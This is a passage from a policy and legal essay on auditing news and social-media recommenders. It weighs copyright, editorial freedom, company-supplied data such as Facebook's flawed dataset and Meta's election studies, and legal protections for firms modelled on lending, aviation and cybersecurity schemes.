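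An audit could work within the same limits, since it publishes percentages and labels. It would have more trouble with another News Media Europe demand, that the "end-products or other outputs" of research stay in scientific use unless publishers license them for the market. Suppose a university trains a small program to recognise political news and offers it to anyone who wants to check a recommender. A newspaper that used the program to examine a rival might need a licence from every publisher whose stories helped train it, even though the program can't reproduce an article.

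The publishers' objection applies most strongly to Senftleben's general research exception, because it would cover partnerships with companies. Banning researchers from passing the articles to their commercial partners would address much of the objection.

Publishers also want data from platforms. News Media Europe complains that platforms' secrecy makes it virtually impossible to get reliable figures on "usage, impressions, clicks, referrals or revenues" for press articles, which publishers need when they negotiate payment. Auditors of social feeds want some of the same figures, so the two groups could be allies against the platforms, though publishers might object if auditors asked for newspapers' own logs.

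### Editorial freedom

Choosing what goes on the front page is an editorial judgement, even when an editor does it by writing rules for software. If the state could order newspapers to open their recommenders to outside auditors, editors might start ranking stories with the auditors in mind. A newspaper that expected an inquiry into political balance might promote a minister's dull speech to improve its figures, even if no official asked it to. The FTC chairman's letter to Apple, prompted by a campaign group's count of stories, shows how quickly an audit can bring a government into an argument about news selection.

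The European Media Freedom Act of 2024 forbids member states and their regulators to interfere in, or try to influence, the editorial policies and decisions of media organisations. It defines editorial responsibility in terms of control over the selection and organisation of content, which fairly describes what a news recommender does. The Act does not restrain the EU's own legislators, but the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires them to respect media freedom too. Neither text addresses whether an order to supply impression logs would count as interference. An auditor would argue that the order does not change how stories are ranked, and a newspaper would answer that it might rank them differently the next day because of the order.

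An American court has accepted a version of the newspaper's argument. A 2018 Maryland law required websites that carried political adverts, including newspapers' sites, to publish details of the adverts and keep records for the state to inspect. In *Washington Post v. McManus* (2019), a federal appeals court held that the state could not enforce these requirements against the newspapers that had sued. If a state may not inspect a newspaper's records of its adverts, it will struggle to justify inspecting how the newspaper ranks its journalism.

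This argument is strong against a right to demand access from newspapers, but almost no law yet creates one. Neither Article 40 DSA nor PATA is aimed at newspapers. The argument is much weaker against immunity for outside audits, which require nothing from the newspaper. Readers have always been free to count the stories on a front page, and many outside auditors are journalists with press freedoms of their own.

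Editorial freedom does not make every editorial decision secret. In *Herbert v. Lando* (1979), the US Supreme Court allowed a man suing for libel to question a television producer about how he had made his programme. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the court treated a platform's curation of its feed as expression, but did not decide whether the same applies to a feed that responds only to how users behave. A newspaper that lets editors tune its recommender therefore has a better constitutional claim than one that ranks by expected clicks, though an outsider may need to inspect the recommender to know which kind it is.

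The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted a recommendation on media pluralism in 2018. It asks governments to encourage platforms and the media to join open, independent efforts to make automated news distribution more transparent and to assess how it affects the range of content people see. For newspapers, encouragement seems wiser than compulsion. A government could misuse a right of inspection to intimidate the press, and an auditor with volunteers can learn a good deal about a newspaper's app without such a right.

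### Who chooses the auditor

Newspapers that take part voluntarily will need contracts. A contract can specify which six months of logs the university gets, which server holds them, who may log in and how long the newspaper has to check a draft for readers' personal data. It can also guarantee that the researchers may publish whatever they find. A contract can suit a small local paper with no data scientists, whereas legislators have to write one rule for all newspapers.

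Researchers have sometimes obtained data through voluntary agreements when legal compulsion failed. Meta supplied data in the European Digital Media Observatory's voluntary pilot, whereas researchers obtained none in almost a year under the DSA's right to internal data. Even the forum that the Zurich researchers deceived had helped with earlier studies. One of its moderators told Retraction Watch that they were "very happy to provide data and aid to researchers", especially those who asked first.

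The problem with access by contract is that the company being audited picks the auditor. In a statement from his office (2026), Senator Coons said, "We cannot let Big Tech grade its own homework." If five universities ask a newspaper for its logs, and three of them have criticised its app before, the newspaper can sign contracts with only the other two. Both teams may do honest work and publish all of it, but the newspaper will still have avoided the people most likely to know where to look for problems.

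Companies can also stop cooperating when they dislike the results. The Knight First Amendment Institute recounts that Facebook broke up the team that ran its CrowdTangle tool after journalists used the tool to write critical stories. A fixed-term contract gives researchers more security than a tool the company can withdraw at will, though the company need not renew the contract.

Under a better contract, the newspaper would agree in advance to admit any qualified team chosen by an independent body, on standard terms for security and publication. The newspaper would know what it was risking, and the researchers would not depend on its goodwill. But the newspapers that most need an audit would also have the strongest reason to refuse to sign.

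## What company data adds to an audit, and whether it can be trusted

A newspaper that refuses to sign a contract cannot stop outsiders from studying its recommender, though it can limit what they see. Supporters of immunity for researchers think outside audits can answer most of the important questions, while the Dagstuhl group thinks the best evidence is in companies' records. Both sides can cite good studies.

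### Apple News from the outside

The Media Research Center's count of Apple News stories in January 2026 did not show whether people or software had chosen them. *Auditing News Curation Systems* (Bandy and Diakopoulos, 2019) avoided that problem by studying the app's Top Stories, which Apple's editors chose, separately from its Trending Stories, which an algorithm chose.

Apple offered no public interface for collecting these lists, and the app's security measures prevented ordinary scraping. So Bandy and Diakopoulos wrote a program that opened the app on simulated iPhones, scrolled to each list and copied the links. To test whether Trending Stories depended on location, they moved one simulated phone to each of the 50 state capitals in turn while another stayed at Apple's headquarters. The two phones always showed the same stories.

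To test for personalisation, the researchers paid people $4 to take a screenshot of the app on their own phones exactly on the hour, then compared it with the list on a simulated phone that had no reading history. Of 83 usable screenshots, 74 contained only stories that were also on the simulated phone. The other nine each had one extra story, which had appeared on the simulated phone's previous list. Those phones were apparently slow to refresh, but the app was not choosing Trending Stories for individual readers.

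Over two months in spring 2019, the researchers collected 1,268 Top Stories and 3,144 Trending Stories. The three most common outlets supplied 45% of the algorithm's choices but only 24% of the editors'. The algorithm also selected more stories about celebrities and entertainment, while the editors chose more about policy and international affairs. This is good evidence for the concern that software narrows the news, and the researchers did not need Apple's consent to gather it.

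Bandy and Diakopoulos could not find out which stories people read, because Apple heavily restricts that data. Their method worked so well only because everyone saw the same Trending Stories. If Apple had personalised the list, a simulated phone would have shown what one invented reader saw, but revealed very little about what the app's 85 million real users saw.

### Experiments on social feeds without the platform's help

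To learn how a feed affects people, researchers have to give similar groups different feeds and compare the results; counting the stories in a feed is not enough. Tucker and Allen (2025), in *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media*, point out that such experiments generally require the platform's collaboration, which platforms rarely give. Three teams have nevertheless run such experiments without it.

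For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues wrote a browser extension that intercepts a volunteer's X feed before it appears. The extension sends the posts to a server, where a language model checks them for hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic behaviour. The server then reorders the posts and returns them, which takes about three seconds.

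In summer 2024, 1,256 American users completed the ten-day study. The extension pushed the hostile posts down the feed for some users and added more for others. Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100, than a control group whose feed stayed the same. Those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder than their own control group. Both estimates are imprecise, and the first effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees.

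Piccardi and colleagues could not see all the posts that X could have shown each person, so to add hostile posts they had to use ones from other volunteers' feeds.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used the same technique on Facebook, Reddit and X at once. It tested five new rankings on 9,386 people over six months around the 2024 presidential election. On average, the new rankings narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other by about 1.5 degrees. People spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit but slightly more on X, so a less divisive feed does not always reduce the time people spend on a platform.

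One ranking, especially relevant to news, added posts from 95 news outlets with varied political leanings, until news made up as much as 15% of the feed. Participants became slightly less polarised, but they did no better on questions about the news and reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. These results give limited support to the view that social feeds should carry more serious journalism.

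Stray's team also recorded 196 million items that participants saw, creating a large impression log without the platforms' help. But the log covers only desktop computers, while most people use social media mainly on their phones. The team also could not test what would happen if a platform changed everyone's feed, because politicians and publishers might then change what they post.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues used a simpler method in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026). In 2023 X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, which showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. The researchers paid people to use a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the study.

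People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved slightly (0.12 standard deviations) towards conservative views on policy and current events. Switching the other way had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after the algorithm was turned off.

Several hundred participants also ran an extension that saved the first 100 posts in each version of their feed. Posts from news outlets made up 27% of the chronological feed but only 11% of the algorithmic one. Conservative and liberal outlets each lost more than half their share. An auditor looking only for political bias between outlets might have missed that the algorithm was demoting news in general.

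Because the team worked independently, it had to take most participants' word that they had kept to their assigned feed, and X could have changed its algorithm during the study without telling anyone. An immunity that protects only data collection, such as the one in the 2025 American amendment, might not cover the browser-extension experiments, because their software reorders feeds.

### What newspapers' own data has revealed

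The Danish tabloid Ekstra Bladet let researchers study its recommenders during the country's 2022 general election. *Algorithmic agenda-setting* (Einarsson, Helles and Lomborg, 2024) reports the results. (Van Drunen and Vrijenhoek at one point give the year as 2019, but the article's full title gives 2022.) The experiment compared 63,721 readers who received personalised recommendations with 16,051 who did not. It was more than eight times the size of the largest of the three social-feed experiments.

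Einarsson and colleagues found that readers who got personalised news saw softer news and a less varied mix of topics, politicians and issues. The effects were small and came partly from changes in what readers chose to read, not only from the software reordering stories.

The researchers warn that even a small effect can matter if it systematically gives some politicians more exposure than others, and that nobody is likely to notice it by chance. This is a strong argument for company data, because detecting a small effect takes a very large sample, and 80,000 newspaper readers seem unlikely to install a browser extension. Ekstra Bladet could also withhold personalised recommendations from a control group of real readers.

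Möller, Trilling and colleagues (2018) reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Do not blame it on the algorithm*, an earlier study of the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant. They took 1,000 articles that the newspaper published during one week in September 2016 and simulated which three articles, from a pool of 21,973, various recommenders would have suggested to someone reading each one. The personalised recommenders used the reading histories of 500 randomly selected users. They compared the results with random choices and with the editors' actual recommendations.

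The researchers measured variety by calculating how far each suggested article's topics were from those of the article on the page. The editors' choices averaged a distance of 91, and random choices averaged 115. A recommender that matched readers with others who had similar histories scored 116, so on this measure personalisation made the selection more varied than the editors did. Most of the other recommenders scored about the same as the editors.

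These results do not necessarily contradict the Danish ones, because the two teams measured different things. A recommender that suggests a recipe to someone reading about football scores well on topic distance but gives the reader no political news. Möller and colleagues found almost no difference between recommenders in how political their suggestions were, and they did not examine political viewpoints.

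Their simulation also stopped after one step. No reader clicked on the suggestions, so the software could not use clicks to adjust its next choices. Möller and colleagues said that researchers should test recommenders on live sites for several months, which would require a newspaper's cooperation.

### The datasets that firms publish

Most researchers who build news recommenders have no such arrangement with a newspaper and rely on public data. Van Drunen and Vrijenhoek identified 171 technical papers from 2022 to 2024 that tested a news recommendation model, and 98 of them used Microsoft's MIND dataset.

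Only about 30% of MIND's articles are news, and the rest cover subjects such as lifestyle, sport and food. Politics accounts for 17% of the news articles, or about 5% of the whole dataset. EB-NeRD, Ekstra Bladet's public dataset, has a similar problem, because only about 28,000 of its 125,000 articles are news.

Ekstra Bladet excluded election periods from EB-NeRD, its public dataset, because readers might behave unusually then, but an auditor may care most about those periods. The newspaper's collaboration with Einarsson's team produced the election evidence that the dataset lacks.

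A company that publishes data can also steer research away from questions about public debate, without hiding or falsifying anything. Microsoft ran a contest to rank MIND's articles by readers' personal interests. The organisers of a 2024 contest using EB-NeRD encouraged entrants to also consider wider values, but chose the winner mainly by how well each system predicted clicks. According to van Drunen and Vrijenhoek, every entry focused on accuracy.

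Another 32 of the 171 papers used private data that the researchers did not share. Readers of those papers have to trust both the researchers and the company that supplied the records.

### The missing half of Facebook's data

Social Science One, a research consortium, was supposed to help rebuild trust in Facebook after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Through it, Facebook gave researchers a huge dataset about links that people had posted publicly at least 100 times since January 2017. The dataset recorded how many people had viewed, clicked and shared each link, broken down by country, age, gender and political leaning.

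In September 2021 researchers learned that the American figures covered only about half of Facebook's US users. Alba (2021) reported in *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* that Facebook had left out everyone whose political leaning it could not detect. According to Andrew Feinberg in The Independent, the Italian researcher Fabio Giglietto had noticed that the data did not match a report Facebook had published.

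Facebook apologised for giving researchers flawed data and blamed a technical error, according to ETCentric's *Facebook Apologizes for Providing Researchers Flawed Data* (2021). By then researchers had been using the data for more than a year. Gary King, who co-chaired Social Science One, said dozens of papers had relied on it, according to a news report quoted in Slashdot's *Facebook Admits It Sent Misinformation Researchers Flawed Data*.

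In an addendum to *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) used the corrected data to recalculate the share of clicks that went to fake news, which fell from 10% to 7%. The error had made Facebook look worse, so the company is unlikely to have made it on purpose.

The team also had independent figures from Nielsen, a company that measures audiences. When the researchers limited Nielsen's records to the links in Facebook's dataset, fake news again made up 7% of clicks. They had seen the gap between 10% and 7% before anyone knew about the error, but other factors could have explained it, such as differences in how the two sources covered phones. Researchers can use independent data to find a discrepancy, but they may need the company's help to explain it.

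Even the corrected dataset could mislead a careless reader, because it includes only links with at least 100 public shares. People who see fake news are more likely to share it publicly, so it makes up a much larger share of clicks in Facebook's dataset than in Nielsen's full records, where it accounted for only 2.5% of clicks from Facebook. Facebook had disclosed the 100-share threshold, so researchers could correct for it.

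### The dispute over Meta's 2020 election studies

Meta, Facebook's parent company, also worked with outside academics on experiments around the 2020 US presidential election. Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the academic team and chose its 15 other members. Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* explains that Meta said it could not restrict the findings, but was closely involved in shaping the questions and methods.

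One of the experiments, reported by Guess and colleagues in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), resembled the later one on X. It compared Facebook and Instagram users who kept the normal algorithm with others who received a chronological feed for three months. The chronological group spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content. The researchers detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes. Meta funded the study and supplied 12 of the co-authors, according to UCD, the Dublin university where one of the study's critics works.

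That critic and five colleagues pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) that the Facebook algorithm had changed during the experiment. Meta had introduced 63 emergency measures, partly to limit false claims of voter fraud after the election, and Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes. For part of the study, the control group was therefore using a version of Facebook with less misinformation than usual.

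Bagchi and colleagues estimated the effect of the emergency measures using the dataset of links that Facebook had shared with researchers. Untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% after the election. Guess and colleagues had reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 41% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency measures caused the whole 24% fall and applied throughout the experiment, the normal algorithm would have made that share only about 22% lower than in the chronological feed.

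This is a rough calculation, because the measures began partway through the experiment and the two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently. Election misinformation may also have been rising at the time, in which case the measures had a larger effect than the 24% figure. But Bagchi and colleagues have a good case that readers should not treat the 41% as describing Facebook's ordinary feed.

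Their criticism does less to weaken the finding on political attitudes. The emergency measures probably widened the difference in untrustworthy content between the two feeds, yet people's attitudes did not measurably diverge. Gauthier and colleagues later offered another explanation for that result. If an algorithm's political effect comes partly from the accounts it leads people to follow, switching it off for three months may not undo that effect.

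Bagchi and colleagues are concerned that a company could change its feed to influence a study without anyone finding out, though they do not show that Meta did so. Guess and colleagues had registered their plans in advance, but Meta had no duty to register changes to its algorithm. The public still does not know the exact timing and effects of most of the 63 measures.

*Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, a later paper in the dispute, raises a similar objection to academics using platforms' own labels. Other researchers cannot easily repeat a study if a company decided which posts counted as political or untrustworthy and did not share its method.

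The project's latest paper, published in July 2026, illustrates both the value of Meta's data and this weakness. In the UTS commentary *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), the computer scientist Marian-Andrei Rizoiu calls the paper good science but doubts some of the conclusions people may draw from it.

The researchers measured what 231 million American Facebook accounts saw. Untrustworthy sources supplied only 1.1% of what the median user saw, but 23% of users received nearly 80% of all the content from those sources. Among the most exposed 2.5%, such sources supplied about 60% of the political and social content they saw from pages and groups. A sample of 9,386 volunteers, as in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, would include only about 235 people from a group that size, even if heavy users of unreliable sources volunteered as readily as everyone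 else.

The researchers then removed most posts by these sources from the feeds of half of the nearly 16,000 consenting users. After three months, they found no change in any of the ten outcomes they tracked on each platform, including belief in false claims.

However, the paper counted a source as untrustworthy only if Meta's fact-checking partners had caught it spreading falsehoods at least twice. It counted any source they had missed as trustworthy, so it may understate how much false content people saw. No one can repeat the experiment in the United States today, because Meta ended its fact-checking programme there in April 2025. UTS also notes that the project's own independent evaluator called the arrangement "independence by permission" and warned against making it the model.

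Some of the academics have since worked without permission too. Guess and Tucker are both among the authors of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge.

### How researchers could check a company's data

Each of the problems above suggests a check, but researchers would need different legal protection to carry out each one.

| Check | What it could reveal | Legal protection needed |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the log with volunteers' recordings of their screens | Missing readers or stories | Immunity for the recording software; a GDPR basis, such as volunteers' explicit consent |
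| Look up test accounts in the log | Missing or altered records | Immunity for accounts in invented names, including from fraud charges |
| Compare totals with public figures or an independent audience panel | Large gaps in coverage | Usually none for public figures; a contract for the panel's data |
| Label the articles again from their full text | Biased or incomplete labels | A copyright exemption for text mining |
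| Match the results to a dated list of changes to the recommender | A change during the study | A duty on the company to disclose changes, with protection for trade secrets |
| Have another team repeat the analysis | Errors by the first team | Permission to keep the data and give others access to it |

Suppose 500 volunteers record the news stories on their screens for a week, and the company then supplies its impression log for that week. If the log omits half of all readers, as Facebook's American data did, about 250 of the volunteers will be missing from it. Even if it omits only a random 1% of readers, the chance that all 500 volunteers appear in it is less than 1%.

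But the people Facebook omitted were those with no detectable political leaning, who are probably less likely to volunteer for a study of political news. Politically active volunteers could therefore have found little wrong with the data. The researchers would need to recruit some people with no interest in politics, and to include phones as well as desktop computers.

Researchers would also have to find each volunteer in a log that uses random codes instead of names. If they told the company who the volunteers were before receiving the log, it could correct only those people's records. The company should therefore deliver the complete log first and then reveal the volunteers' codes, with the volunteers' consent. Asking volunteers to download their own data from the company would be easier, but it is a weaker check because both sets of records would come from the company.

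Test accounts let researchers know exactly what each account saw without having to recruit users. But they are legally riskier, and the company might remove them from the log along with other fake accounts. An honest company could do this as part of ordinary data cleaning, so researchers should ask for its cleaning rules before treating a missing account as evidence of a fault.

None of these comparisons would have revealed Meta's emergency measures, because a log can be accurate even when the feed it records is unusual. To detect such measures, researchers need to know what the company changed and when. A vetted researcher could request records of those changes under Article 40 DSA, but American researchers have no similar right. They could run the same test accounts every day and look for sudden shifts in what the accounts are shown, but they would still have to ask the company whether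 a shift came from a change in its algorithm or in the news.

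## Whether a firm can be protected from what an audit finds

An impression log that passes such checks is also good evidence for a court. Suppose a newspaper's app places job adverts among its recommended stories. The paper has 200,000 subscribers, half of them women, and it gives a university six months of logs. The researchers find that the recommender showed an advert for an engineering job to 20,000 of the men and 4,000 of the women. The software did this because it had learned that men clicked on such adverts more often, not because anyone had programmed it to.

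The American PATA bill would protect a platform from claims about sharing data with researchers, but not from claims about what its recommender did. Suppose two readers sue a newspaper. One objects that it gave her reading history to a university without a proper legal basis under the GDPR. A law that protects firms for sharing logs with researchers could defeat her claim. The other, an engineer looking for work, complains that the newspaper's app never showed her a job advert. That law would not defeat her claim, because she would have had it even if the log had never left the newspaper's server.

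Discussions of a safe harbour for data sharing often don't distinguish liability for sharing the data (transfer liability) from liability for the conduct the data reveal (findings liability). A newspaper's lawyer may worry more about findings liability, because without the audit the engineer would probably never learn that she had a claim.

Meta has already faced discrimination claims over who sees adverts on Facebook. In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the Dutch equality body, found that Meta had discriminated by sex in how Facebook's algorithm distributed job adverts, though the Institute's findings are not legally binding. In *Liapes v. Meta* (2023), a California appeals court let a woman proceed with a claim that Facebook had kept insurance adverts from her because of her age and sex.

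### The self-testing privilege in lending

American lending law protects some findings. In 1996 Congress added a privilege for self-testing to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination in lending, and a similar one to the Fair Housing Act. A bank might test its own staff with paired applicants, as fair-housing groups test landlords. Under the U.S. Code, the results "may not be obtained or used by any applicant, department, or agency" in a case or investigation under the lending act.

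The detailed conditions are in the CFPB's *Incentives for self-testing and self-correction*, a rule from the US consumer-finance regulator:

- The lender tests voluntarily, specifically to check whether it is complying with the lending act.
- The test produces information that the lender could not get from its existing records.
- If the results show that a violation probably occurred, the lender takes appropriate corrective action.
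- Nobody with lawful access to the results voluntarily discloses them to applicants, regulators or the public, and the lender does not use them to defend itself.

Corrective action means finding the policy that probably caused the violation, working out how far the problem extends, and fixing it. If the test identifies a real applicant whom the bank wronged, the bank must offer that person a remedy, such as the loan and compensation. It does not have to search its files for other victims. A judge can inspect the results in private, so the bank's opinion that nothing needs correcting is not final.

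The privilege also has limits that help applicants. The bank cannot hide that it ran a test, or the test's method and dates. The privilege does not cover lawsuits brought only under a state's fair-lending law. Once a court finds a violation, or the bank admits one, the court can use the results to set the penalty or remedy.

The newspaper could not get this kind of protection for its impression log. The CFPB rule excludes statistical analysis of existing loan files, and an impression log is a similar business record. The university would also destroy the privilege by publishing. A newspaper could meet equivalent conditions by running its own test accounts and keeping the results confidential, but then the public would learn nothing from the audit.

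BankersOnline, a trade publication, called the regulators' definition of a self-test "very narrow". A narrow definition makes sense because, if analyses of old files were privileged, a bank could label its most damaging internal studies as self-tests and keep them from the people it had turned down.

There is little public evidence on whether the privilege has led banks to test more. The rule makes this hard to study, because banks that publish their results lose the protection.

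### Aviation's incident reports

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) launched a reporting scheme in 1975, a few months after an airliner crash in Virginia killed 92 people. The agency wanted pilots and others to report mistakes that had not yet caused an accident. In return, it offered a limited waiver of discipline and promised not to use the reports against them.

The scheme failed within a year. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) recounts that people in aviation distrusted the FAA because they believed it had manipulated or left out data in an earlier study of near-collisions. So in August 1975 the FAA and NASA agreed that NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, would collect the reports instead, and it began doing so in April 1976. NASA removes the names and returns the part of the form that identifies the sender.

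FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes two protections. The FAA may not use the reports, or information derived from them, in enforcement, except for crimes and accidents. It also waives fines and licence suspensions for someone who:

- broke a rule inadvertently;
- was not involved in a crime or accident, and did not show a lack of competence;
- has had no violation found against them in the previous five years;
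- sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they should have known about it.

The FAA can still find that the person broke the rule. It can also investigate an incident that it hears about from another source.

The original waiver was more generous, because one person's report could protect everyone involved in the incident. The FAA complained that it could no longer enforce its rules properly. In 1979 its head, Langhorne Bond, tried to abolish what he called "blanket immunity", but after protests the FAA settled for a narrower waiver.

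According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, the scheme received about 400 reports a month at first and 8,841 a month in 2023. William Reynard, who directed it, wrote that it had received over 297,000 reports in more than 19 years, an average of about 1,300 a month. Most of the growth therefore came after the FAA narrowed the waiver.

Reynard argues in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that a scheme could conceivably succeed without waiving penalties, but that a bar on using the reports for enforcement is essential. The FAA's failed 1975 scheme offered both protections and pilots still stayed away, which suggests that a trusted recipient matters at least as much. But NASA's arrival also brought the support of the main aviation organisations, so the causes are hard to separate. Even with more reports, the FAA acknowledges that many incidents go unreported and that some people report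 to reduce their own culpability.

In a similar scheme for news, an independent data centre could receive logs from several newspapers and remove the papers' names before regulators saw the findings. This might work for faults the papers caught early. But the engineer has already missed the advert, so her case is more like an accident than a near miss, and aviation's protections do not cover accidents. The FAA also waives only its own penalties, so an injured passenger can still sue.

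### Cybersecurity information sharing

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 comes closer to the protection for data sharing that the Dagstuhl group wanted. It encourages companies to warn the government and each other about signs of an attack, such as a malicious website. Under the U.S. Code, "no cause of action shall lie or be maintained" against a private company for sharing or receiving this information as the act allows. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) lists further protections, including an exemption from antitrust liability.

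The act also allows federal agencies to use the information only for listed purposes, and no regulator may use it to take action against a company's "lawful activities". Because this last clause covers only lawful activities, it does not itself excuse a company that broke the law.

Newspapers would need much broader legal protection than companies that share cybersecurity warnings, because an impression log describes the newspaper's own actions, whereas a warning mostly describes an attacker's. Companies must also remove irrelevant personal information from a warning, but a log without individual reading histories is of little use for finding out who missed a job advert.

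The act is in force, but only through short renewals. It lapsed on 1 October 2025 and Congress revived it on 12 November (McDonald Hopkins, *The uncertain future of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*). It was due to expire again on 30 January 2026, four days before the next renewal became law (Inside Privacy, 2026, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026*). It now expires on 11 December 2026 (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). The House's defence bill would extend the act for ten years, but the Senate's version would not. Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, has blocked a long renewal because he wants it paired with limits on government pressure on social platforms over speech.

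The 35 business groups campaigning for renewal argue that fast sharing depends on legal certainty. Figures for the government's automated sharing service only modestly support this. The number of participants from outside the federal government rose from 74 in 2016 to 252 in 2020, then fell to 87 in 2024, although the legal protection was in force the whole time, according to *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), a report by the Homeland Security Department's inspector general. The volume of warnings rose from about 1 million in 2023 to more than 10 million in 2024, mainly because one company joined. It supplied 89% of the warnings in one of the service's collections and 83% in another.

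The inspector general partly blamed the government for recruiting too few participants. Companies also share warnings outside this service, so the decline may overstate the problem. Michael Daniel, who runs an association of companies that exchange such warnings, said he had not seen "too much change" in sharing while the law lacked a long-term renewal, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting. Legal protection may therefore help companies that already want to share, but on its own it does not seem to make companies much keener to do so.

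### What protection would cost the engineer

A legislator who wanted to encourage newspapers to share their logs could protect them from an audit's findings in several ways.

| Rule | What the newspaper gains | What it costs the engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody may use the research as evidence | Neither she nor a regulator can rely on the study | Her best proof, and perhaps her only proof |
| Regulators may not impose penalties | No fine | She can still sue, but newspapers have less reason to prevent such faults |
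| Only firms that correct the fault get protection | Whichever of the two protections above the law offers, if it fixes the recommender | Possibly her compensation, unless correction includes paying the people harmed |

The effect of an evidence bar depends on its wording. If it covers only the university's study and copy of the log, the engineer knows from the study what to ask for and can ask a court to make the newspaper produce the original log. If the bar also covers information derived from the research, as in aviation, the newspaper could argue that her whole case came from the study and that she cannot use the original log either. A legislator who chose the broader wording should at least state that ordinary business records remain available to claimants.

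Requiring correction helps future readers more than past ones. The newspaper could stop using sex, or close substitutes for it, to distribute job adverts, but by then somebody else would have the engineering job. Compensation is also difficult. The app would have shown the advert to 16,000 more women if it had treated them as it treated men, but nobody can tell from the log which women those were or which of them would have applied. The lending rule avoids this difficulty by requiring a remedy only for people whom the test identifies. A law for recommenders could instead require the newspaper to notify all the women it might have affected, although that would probably encourage lawsuits.

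The main dispute is about how many audits would take place without protection. Suppose 100 newspapers have the same fault. If 10 would allow an audit without protection and 40 would allow one with it, protection leads to 30 more recommenders being fixed, but readers of the first 10 papers lose evidence they would otherwise have had. If protection raises the number only from 10 to 12, the case for it looks much weaker, because those readers lose the same evidence and only two more recommenders are fixed. None of the three American schemes provides a reliable estimate of this effect, and the cybersecurity figures give reason to doubt it would be large.

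Evidence bars also fit badly with published research. A judge hearing the engineer's case had to ignore the finding that the app had hidden the advert from women, even though anyone could read it. A better arrangement for academic audits would reduce the regulator's penalties if a newspaper shared its log honestly and promptly fixed the fault, but leave readers' claims intact. This would not satisfy a lawyer whose main fear is damages, but removing that fear would require people harmed by the recommender to give up compensation so that the research could happen.

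Rewarding a newspaper with such protection makes no sense after an outside audit, because the findings come from volunteers or test accounts and the newspaper shared nothing.

### Protection for firms that test their AI

Legislators have started to offer similar protection to companies that test AI systems. Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, gave companies a defence if they found a violation through methods such as internal review or adversarial testing (deliberately trying to make a system fail) and then fixed it. They also had to follow a recognised framework for managing AI risks. A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 has a comparable defence for violations that companies find through testing.

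Both states left enforcement to the attorney general, so these defences do not take away a private claim under another discrimination law. The Texas defence would rarely matter in a case like the engineer's, because the Texas ban on AI discrimination requires intent and the newspaper's software merely learned from clicks.

In 2025, the policy writer Dean Ball proposed a larger exchange, in which private bodies licensed by government would certify developers of the most advanced AI models, and certified developers would get protection from some lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models. The protection would encourage developers to accept continuing outside scrutiny, which a single test cannot provide. But someone harmed by a certified model could lose a claim because a certifier made a mistake, and certifiers that depend on developers' fees may be reluctant to fail those developers.

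Supporters of such protection argue that the law currently puts a company that looks for bias at a disadvantage to one that doesn't, because looking creates a document that its opponents can use in court. Some people harmed by biased software would be better off if the company found and fixed the bias, even if they could not sue over the test.

Critics reply that a privilege would help companies hide misconduct. In the 1990s, many American states passed similar laws that made companies' environmental audits confidential. The federal Environmental Protection Agency opposed those laws because they concealed evidence of violations and undermined the public's right to know. Its own policy reduces penalties without keeping violations secret. A company that finds a violation, generally reports it within 21 days, corrects it and meets several other conditions can avoid the punitive part of a fine,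 but the agency can still recover what the company saved by breaking the law.

Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu, writing for the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, have warned of "audit-washing", in which a weak audit gives a company unearned credibility. A carelessly drafted privilege would make this easier, because a company could publish the audits it passed and suppress the ones it failed. The lending rule partly prevents this by removing the privilege from any test a bank publishes or uses in its defence. But a bank can still publish a favourable test and keep an unfavourable one private, so a law for recommenders should require companies to register every protected audit before it starts.

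### Research as a source of supervision in the EU

EU law takes nearly the opposite approach for very large platforms. According to the DSA's preamble, researchers' findings on systemic risks should inform regulators and the public as well as the platforms. If vetted researchers found that a social feed hid job adverts from women, the European Commission could investigate whether the platform had properly assessed and reduced the risk of discrimination. The Commission would not need the researchers' copy of the data, because it can order the platform to supply data directly.

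The platform gets no immunity in return. Users can seek compensation for harm caused by a breach of the DSA. Under EU rules on equal treatment of men and women at work, if a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the burden of proof can shift to the other side. A published audit could help establish those facts, although a newspaper or platform might argue that the rules do not apply to a company that only distributes an employer's adverts.

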